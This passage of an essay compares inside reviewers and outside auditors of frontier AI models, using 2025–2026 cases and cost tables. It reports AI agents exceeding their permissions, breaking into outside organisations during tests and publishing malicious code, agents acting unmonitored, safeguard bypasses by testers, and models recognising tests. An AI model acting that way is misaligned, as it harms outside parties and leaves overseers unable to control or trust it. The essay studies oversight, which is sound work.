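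How long a review's benefit lasts depends partly on how quickly the product changes. When a factory puts a guard on a saw after an inspection, the guard protects people for years, and Johnson and colleagues counted injuries over five. If a major AI model comes out every 110 days and each one needs new safeguards, covering five years would take about 17 reviews. But a rule that stops a project manager from waiving safety requirements, which the Columbia investigators wanted at NASA, would be as useful for the next model as for the current one. Findings about authority and reporting lines should therefore carry over to AI better than findings about how many faults one inspection prevents.

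The Gujarat reform depended on an agreed way to measure pollution. An engineer could sample the same pollutant at the same pipe as the auditor and compare the two numbers, which made it possible to pay auditors for accuracy. Two AI auditors who test the same biology safeguard may use different prompts, spend different amounts of time and disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer. If they reach different conclusions, it is unclear which auditor should be paid less. Planting known faults for auditors to find would help. NASA's software reviewers had a milder version of this problem because they could check a program against its written requirements, whereas there is no complete list of things an AI model must never do.

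Better incentives also help only when reviewers are able to do the job. The auditors in Gujarat could measure pollution accurately, and mostly did once they had good reasons to. In Redwood Research's test, auditors who had no client to please still missed most of the planted flaws. Changing who picks and pays AI auditors could stop them from hiding the flaws they find, but it wouldn't make them better at finding flaws. The 80% fall in false reports is also a poor forecast for AI, because false reporting was widespread in Gujarat to begin with and nobody has shown that AI auditors do anything similar.

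The way people respond to pressure and consequences probably carries over best to AI companies. Boeing's in-house reviewers felt pressure from colleagues who wanted to stay on schedule, and Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories for their next job. Factories cleaned up when a bad report could shut them down, and thrifts took more risks when nobody was supervising them. These responses don't depend on how a dye factory or a mortgage lender operates, so an AI company's managers and reviewers would probably respond similarly.

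The greatest difference between auditing AI and auditing other industries is in what happens during a test. A factory can run its filters just for the auditor, and patients did slightly better in the weeks when inspectors were in the hospital. Surprise visits reduce that problem because people can't prepare for them, and embedded evaluators might do the same at an AI company by being there all year. But even when the staff are surprised, a model may be able to tell from the wording of a question that it is being tested. An auditor would have to make her tests look like ordinary work, or examine records of what the model did for real users.

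## What have reviewers of AI models found so far?

Reviewers of frontier AI models have a much shorter public record than factory or hospital inspectors, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026. For each case, we can ask what the reviewers found, whether the developer already knew, and what changed afterwards. The third question is usually the hardest to answer because companies rarely explain which warning led to which decision.

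### A release that OpenAI cancelled

The clearest public case of internal review stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release the model to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

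By mid-November OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi listed among the new models in *AI #195*. If OpenAI meant it to replace GPT-6.1, the failed tests delayed a new Astra by roughly two to seven weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new version is actually better at respecting its permissions or only did better on the tests.

If the New York Times is right, OpenAI ignored its staff's warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In September it did act on bad test results, perhaps because the attack had shown the harm that ignoring a warning could do. So the reviewers could have become more useful even if they got no better at finding faults.

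### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the tests dated back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The public learned about the first test at least three months after it happened, though Anthropic may have known sooner.

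Anthropic apparently describes the same incidents in its stock-offering documents and blames an outside testing partner for the open internet connection, but Anthropic's own checks didn't stop the sessions either. The reviewers were looking for dangerous abilities in the models, but the fault was in the test. An engineer could have found it by trying to reach an outside website from the test system before giving a model access.

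In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had responded to the incidents by halting outside hacking evaluations and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported that the company disclosed a fourth incident in September. If that incident also happened before 30 July, Anthropic either hadn't found it by then or chose not to mention it.

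OpenAI also let its agents out of a test in July, and Anthropic may have cancelled releases that nobody outside the company has heard of, so these two cases don't show that OpenAI has good inside reviewers and Anthropic has bad ones.

### Faults that government testers reported

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of faults found by government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute.

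OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* reports that the American testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British testers reported weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the company made repairs to those safeguards too.

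Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes several ways the testers got past its safeguards. Anthropic changed the design of the safeguards in response to one of them, because blocking only that method would have left similar ones available.

The answers to all three questions are good here. The testers found real faults, the companies hadn't known about at least some of them, and repairs followed. The testers' marginal value is still unknown, because neither company's account establishes what its own staff would have found. The repairs were also fairly easy to agree to, because a day's work on a security flaw is a small burden for a developer, and refusing would look negligent.

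More recently, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. The two found several new faults, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the repairs.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

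It's harder to say what counts as catching a problem when the reviewer is judging an argument. METR has judged the arguments in three of Anthropic's risk reports, and its conclusions became more critical after the first.

The first report covered sabotage, the risk that a model would deliberately work against the people using it. According to METR's (2025) summary, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed. Anthropic had given it the unredacted report, written answers to its questions and interviews with important staff. METR also read a draft critique by Anthropic's internal reviewers, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

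Reading that critique probably improved METR's review, because METR could start from the problems that insiders had already noticed. It also made the two reviews less independent, so if METR and the inside team raised the same ten objections, we couldn't use the overlap to estimate how many problems both had missed.

The second report, from February 2026, had a section on whether AI was speeding up AI research. A developer whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked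 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

These objections mean that a reader of the February report had little reason to believe Anthropic's conclusion, though they don't show that it was wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on evidence Anthropic had not made public, including its internal tests of research ability.

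The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for automated research, changes to how the company reviews its risk reports, and a section on redactions and transparency. METR's criticism may have prompted some of these revisions, but the models had also improved since February. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure that improvement, so it lowered its confidence in its own assessment. Identifying METR's contribution would require a record linking each revision to the comment that prompted it.

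METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its review of the August report, on 5 November. The reviewers agree that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but they find it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. The August report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

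The two statements are compatible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and someone who read only the public report might have assumed the company was far from its threshold. According to Scripps News, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

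METR based that judgement on a much larger investigation, published the same day. For about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed came from AI. According to METR's account, quoted at length in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they had test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, records of computing and of the code Anthropic's staff wrote, surveys of those staff and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met them often and spent a lot of time gathering data.

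After weighing all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as a coding problem whose answer a program can check. Progress on messier tasks may have sped up less. METR's main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

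METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes this estimate as very uncertain. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old speed and 80% of the increase comes from AI, it would move at 1.2 times its old speed without AI. AI would therefore make it about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2).

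So whether research is twice as fast depends on what it is compared with. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in August that its research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. That could still have been true in October, even though the company was moving twice as fast as in the past. If a threshold doesn't specify which comparison to use, people can disagree about whether it has been met when someone has to act on it.

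Staff surveys gave far higher numbers. People who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The answers came from quick polls on the company's Slack messaging system, and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. For example, if coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

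### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic had also refused a few of METR's requests for data. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

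Scripps News reports that METR's team had internal disagreements and uncertainty, but settled on a doubling as its best estimate. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another team with the same access might have chosen a different number.

The redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle objections to METR's conclusion. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. He finds that the test scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the main evidence that Anthropic left unredacted.

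Both could be right. 80,000 Hours reports that METR repeated its calculation with different statistical methods, tests and sets of models, and nearly always got a figure around 2. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected public data to cast doubt on the result but came away convinced. But Ord's objection is about what the scores mean, and repeating the calculation can't fully answer it. Readers who can't see the rest of the evidence should probably put the speed-up between 1.4 and 2, and give some weight to the fact that METR has seen more of it.

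Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. In his full statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would make the danger worse. That concern is reasonable, but it also gives a developer grounds to remove the most alarming evidence, because evidence of a large speed-up often shows how to achieve one.

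### Was the finding new, and did anything change?

Much of what METR found was not new to Anthropic, which had supplied the data. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Both earlier figures fall within METR's confidence interval, so METR didn't find an obvious error in the company's estimates.

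The finding was new to many people outside the company, including some experts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and has since said he was seriously wrong. A review can therefore be valuable even if the developer learns little from it, because it may change the decisions of legislators, customers and other researchers.

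According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic later changed its position and said in a stock-offering document that it had crossed its threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was still evaluating the implications. METR's review may have led Anthropic to admit this sooner, but McCandlish had said on 5 November that the company was preparing its own analysis, so it might have reached the same conclusion a few weeks later without the review.

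On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start the main training of its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, to improve security and the model's behaviour. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The training delay may not have resulted from METR's findings, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October, ten days before METR published. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the two announcements describe the same delay, and that nobody outside the company can check the old date or the new one. METR's staff had been at Anthropic since August, so their questions could have influenced the decision before the findings were published, but there is no public evidence that they did.

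A developer can fix a flaw in a day much more easily than it can slow down its research. The government testers' findings led to quick repairs partly because the repairs took little effort. If METR is right, acting on its finding could set Anthropic back by months and lose it a great deal of revenue, so a slower response would not mean that METR was a worse reviewer.

### Which findings become public?

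The public cases are a biased sample of all reviews. Companies decide which reviewers to invite, and often which findings become public. They have little reason to announce faults that their own staff found and fixed, but when inside reviewers miss something serious, the result may be a break-in that makes the news. The public therefore hears about a larger share of inside reviewers' failures than of their successes.

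Outside auditors have nearly the opposite problem. They want to publish what they find, partly to show donors and clients that they are useful. If they miss a fault, people will usually blame the developer for it. The table uses invented numbers to show how far this could distort a comparison.

| | Inside reviewers | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults found | 90 | 10 |
| Finds that become public | 2 | 8 |
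| Serious faults missed | 10 | 10 |
| Misses that become public | 4 | 1 |
| Real detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| Rate in the public cases | 33% (2 of 6) | 89% (8 of 9) |

Someone who judged reviewers by the public cases would pick the wrong ones. The bias could instead favor a developer's own reviewers, if the developer boasts about its own tests and blocks an outside auditor's most damaging findings. We can't correct for the bias without knowing how many internal and external cases are missing.

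The same problem affects comparisons between companies. We know more about the weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports than in most because Anthropic let METR read the unredacted versions. A company that never gives reviewers access will have no critical reviews. Joint exercises help somewhat. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents that developers use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But all four had agreed to take part, so they may be more open than the industry as a whole.

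Some conclusions hold despite the bias, because one genuine case proves that something can happen, however many other cases are hidden. We know that inside review can stop a release, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. We also know that outside testers can find faults a developer has missed, because they found at least two in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

We can't calculate a detection rate from those two flaws, though. In tests with planted faults, human auditors missed most of the well-hidden ones. We can't tell from the public cases whether auditors do better on real faults, because faults that everyone missed don't enter the record until they cause an incident.

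Nobody can say whether METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was right, because nobody has independently measured that pace. Anthropic's later admission is only weak confirmation, since the company and METR were working from much the same data.

Medical journals deal with a similar problem by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before it starts, so others can notice when results never appear. AI developers and auditors could similarly announce each outside review when it begins. The public would then know how many reviews ended without a report, but would still not hear about faults that inside reviewers fixed quietly.

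## When is money better spent on inside reviewers, and when on outside auditors?

Suppose a developer has another $2 million to spend on safety review. The public cases are too biased for it to use in deciding whether to hire more of its own reviewers or bring in an outside auditor. It has to consider what each is good at, and what each would find that the other would miss.

Inside reviewers usually have better access and work faster. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, summarizing earlier research in *Public vs Private Bodies*, write that a company's own auditors know the product, can see internal information and are available immediately. An employee can test a safeguard the same afternoon a colleague changes it, while an outsider may have to wait for a contract first.

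Access during training matters because some dangers arise long before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues for letting outsiders in earlier in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

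Developers can also protect their secrets more easily with inside reviewers. They worry that outside evaluators could take what they learn to a rival, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Employees also leave for rivals, though, which reduces the advantage of using inside reviewers.

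Outside auditors can be more independent than inside reviewers, and they are easier to believe. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that review their own safety work. But Stein and colleagues warn that when a company picks its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient so that the company will pick her again.

Neither inside reviewers nor outside auditors have better expertise overall. Inside reviewers know their own model best, but an outside specialist may know far more about a subject such as viruses. VentureBeat reported that after Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic said no single team could explore every useful idea for a test.

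Inside reviewers are suited to frequent jobs, such as checking every change to a safeguard during training, while outside auditors are suited to checking claims that customers, insurers and regulators need to trust. When either could do the work, the choice depends on what each would add.

### Cost per fault

In the example of the overlap method, inside reviewers found 40 faults and auditors found 25, with 20 in common. Suppose the inside reviewers cost $8 million and the auditors $2 million. The average cost per fault found is then $200,000 for the inside reviewers and $80,000 for the auditors. Based on these averages alone, a manager might shrink the inside team and hire more auditors.

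But either team alone would have found the 20 shared faults. Dropping the auditors would save the developer $2 million and miss 5 faults, while dropping the inside reviewers would save $8 million and miss 20. Both work out to $400,000 saved for each fault missed. The auditors' average cost per fault is low only because the developer was already paying its own staff to find most of the faults they found.

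These figures are for dropping a whole team. To decide where to spend an extra $1 million, the developer needs to know what each team would find next. Those faults will probably cost more to find than the earlier ones, because people tend to find the easy ones early. Dated records of what each team found would help the developer estimate this. If the auditors' last $1 million of work turned up two faults that nobody else had found, and the inside reviewers' last $1 million turned up one, the extra money is probably better spent on the auditors.

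Counting faults also gives a trivial fault the same weight as a catastrophic one. Suppose fixing a minor fault prevents $100,000 of harm on average, and fixing a severe one prevents $10 million. The table counts only the faults the other team missed and assumes the developer fixes all of them.

| | Inside reviewers | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $8 million | $2 million |
| Faults the other team missed | 20 | 5 |
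| Severe faults among these | 3 | 1 |
| Harm averted | $31.7 million | $10.4 million |
| Harm averted per dollar | $3.96 | $5.20 |

The auditors are now better value. But if the one severe fault they found turned out to be minor, the auditors would prevent only $500,000 of harm, or 25 cents per dollar spent, and the inside reviewers would be much better value. The ranking can depend on how severe a single fault is judged to be, so neither team should grade the severity of its own findings.

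The ranking can also change if managers don't repair everything. Suppose they repair only half of what their own staff report, but everything the auditors report, because the auditors will publish it. With both teams, the developer repairs 35 faults, made up of the auditors' 25 and half of the 20 that only the staff found. Without the auditors it would repair 20, so the auditors account for 15 repairs at about $133,000 each. Without the inside reviewers it would repair 25, so they account for 10 repairs at $800,000 each. The staff had already found ten of the auditors' 15 extra faults, so the developer might do better to act on more of its staff's reports, which would cost much less than another audit.

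### When they help each other, and when one replaces the other

Outside auditors can make inside reviewers' work more reliable by checking the evidence, as METR did with the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. A second survey by the same staff might have repeated the mistakes of the first.

Outside auditors need good inside reviewers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI has since dismissed, was the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. A developer that loses such people will probably get less from its next outside investigation.

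Sometimes most of an audit's value is in its unpublished findings. In a three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA. OpenAI's engineers needed the details to fix the problem, but an attacker could have used them too.

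A developer that treats outside auditors as a replacement for inside reviewers can end up finding fewer faults. Suppose the developer in the example hires its auditors for $2 million and then halves its inside team, reducing that team's cost to $4 million. The smaller team finds 26 faults and the auditors find 25, but 13 of these are the same, so together they find 38 (26 + 25 − 13). The full inside team found 40 on its own. The developer has saved $2 million overall but finds two fewer faults. The auditors' report would still list 25 faults, so customers would see no sign of the change.

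Both companies deny intending this. Anthropic says embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. OpenAI describes outside tests as a supplement to its own. Outsiders can't check either claim unless the companies publish how many hours their inside reviewers work before and after the auditors arrive.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI set in late 2026

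In September Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". The Indian Express cites two people familiar with the later negotiations as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have relaxed its position. Anthropic said this account didn't match all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

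A week later, Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access, as NDTV reported:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
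- Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR's team of six was the only one in this tier when Anthropic announced the system.

Anthropic gave the six METR staff laptops and office space. It also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic generally withholds the design of its models from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

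OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and will test the company's monitoring.
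- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic and with those of the earlier review of OpenAI's monitoring.

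| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal code and documents, with an escort on site | About what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model design | Data about agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
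| Redactions | Sensitive information | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | A broad summary | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Two reports |
| Can the evaluators discuss redactions publicly? | No | Yes | Yes |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has unusual rules about conversations with employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. If an approved employee reveals a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest employees for approval, and that OpenAI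 may withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Von Arx objects that the assessors' tasks are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the terms fall short, but calls the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable.

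Some of the assessors are also dissatisfied. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and that its head of research complained that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce said it did not have employee-level access either.

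OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

Anthropic's terms are broader, but METR's team may be too small to make full use of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the team's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their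 time keeping up with documents.

If Krell is right, a narrow task has some advantages, because six people are more likely to reach an answer when they have four questions than when they have a whole company to examine. It becomes a problem when the developer picks the questions, or when the evaluators can't get the evidence they need to answer them. Researchers at Nightingale fear that lack of access to evidence will keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

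Anthropic's promise not to veto findings also means less than it seems to, because its redactions left outsiders largely unable to check METR's November conclusion. A better test of these agreements would be how much of the important evidence remains after redaction. The evaluators could report that as a rough percentage without revealing any of the evidence.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

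Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, while donors pay for most of METR's. OpenAI is providing Apollo with computing power, but it's unclear whether any of OpenAI's four assessors also receive a fee. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The best-known warning about auditors paid by the companies they assess comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. If an agency refused to give a bundle the top grade, the bank could take its business to a more lenient one. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl fears that AI auditors will face the same pressure and compete to be fast and cheap. He argues that AI may be worse in one respect, because some buyers will also want the auditor to be lenient. Someone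 buying a building doesn't want it to burn down, but a company buying an AI model may prefer more features if strangers will bear most of the risk.

Scholl is criticising a plan for licensed private verifiers that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom supports. Under this plan, the government sets the safety results that developers must achieve and licenses private organisations to check them. Developers join voluntarily and get some protection from lawsuits in return. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed something similar.

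Its supporters argue that this separates technical facts from political choices and encourages verifiers to develop better tests. Their main protection against lenient verifiers is that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that fails. Hadfield and Clark would also let a verifier impose penalties on developers, so it could punish a breach without dropping the developer as a customer.

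Scholl replies that the rating agencies had government approval too. Their penalties came about a decade late and never threatened to put them out of business. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants paid a fine of only $745,000. Revoking a verifier's licence after a catastrophe would do little for the victims, and a government might hesitate to close one of only three or four verifiers.

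The threat would be stronger if the government could detect bad work before a disaster. It could, for example, give each verifier a model with a planted fault and suspend verifiers that keep missing faults others find. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. They also want standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

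Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve tests. But random assignment need not remove the reward for accuracy. Gujarat's regulator assigned pollution auditors at random, and the accurate ones still earned more. A lottery could also give more work to verifiers that found more planted faults. Rewarding accuracy in either way depends on measuring it, which is much harder for AI than for pollution.

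Another option is pooled funding, in which developers pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly. The money would not be hard to find, since a 0.1% charge on Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue would have raised about $17 million, as much as METR's share of the 2024 grant.

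But a fund solves only part of the problem, because an auditor who needs the developer's permission to enter has a reason to be gentle, whoever pays her. The Hugging Face investigators worried about discouraging future invitations even though OpenAI wasn't paying them. The fund would also need a right to send auditors in, under a law or a contract that the developer couldn't easily cancel.

### Government auditors

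A government can give its own auditors that right. The table summarises how Stein and colleagues describe four kinds of auditor, though real auditors can differ from these simplified types.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | Under public scrutiny | Inflexible | Grows if the public cares about the risk | Legal powers and security clearances |
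| Private auditor whom the government appoints | Must do good work to get reappointed | Slowed by tendering | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
| Private auditor whom the company selects | May be lenient to get rehired | Flexible | Specialist | Depends on security clearance |
| Inside reviewer | Serves the company's interests | Available immediately | Knows the product | Internal |

Across the nine systems, governments did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market, as in cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Private auditors did more where there were many products or companies to check and each could do less harm, as with radio devices and company accounts.

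Frontier AI looks more like nuclear power in these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that government bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, supervised by government, could check security and management and run simpler tests that only require chatting with the model. There are so few frontier developers that even a slow government body might keep up.

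Stein and colleagues estimate that government auditing in a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditors, and that investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen. They based this on an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Anthropic alone took in about two thirds of that in the third quarter of 2026, so the estimate may now be too low. Government agencies would also have to compete with AI companies' salaries, as METR does.

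The study by Stein and colleagues describes who audits what, without measuring which arrangement works best. It counts aircraft safety among the fields with heavy government involvement, but Boeing's employees did much of the safety work on the FAA's behalf. A government can have full legal authority over an audit and still depend on the company to carry it out.

### How much confidence does an audit justify?

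Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit was. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from judging mostly one system to examining the whole company.

- Level 1 matches the best outside reviews that existed in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at how the company manages risk. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
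- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had seriously deceived them.

METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to level 2 than Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, because METR can look across the company, while Apollo has to stay within agreed claims. Neither team could rule out deception, because a developer could keep a dangerous experiment off the systems that evaluators can search. An insurer who read "level 2" on a report would know to allow for that possibility, but she would learn almost nothing from the words "independently audited".

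A level also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold. For example, a finding about a biology safeguard might no longer apply once the developer retrains the model.

How a developer should divide its budget depends partly on how long an audit will stay accurate. An outside audit of who can override a hold on a release may stay accurate for a year, so it's worth paying for a thorough one. An audit of a safeguard that changes every week will soon be out of date, so the developer would probably get more from inside reviewers who test every change, with an outside auditor repeating a random sample of their tests.

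## Are people whose job is to constrain others undervalued?

A developer may spend too little on safety review overall, however it divides the money between inside reviewers and outside auditors. One reason is that people outside the company bear much of the harm that review could prevent. Public choice, which studies how incentives shape the decisions people make in politics and organisations, suggests another reason. The managers who decide on a review may gain nothing from it, even when it would benefit the whole company.

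A reviewer is undervalued if giving her more money or authority would do more good than it costs. The argument that this is normal has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost of a constraint falls now, on a few people who know who they are.
2. The benefit goes to a great many people, most of them later.
3. Nobody sees a harm that didn't happen, so the person who prevented it gets no credit.
4. The people a reviewer constrains influence her budget and her career.
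5. So she gets less money and authority than her work is worth to society.

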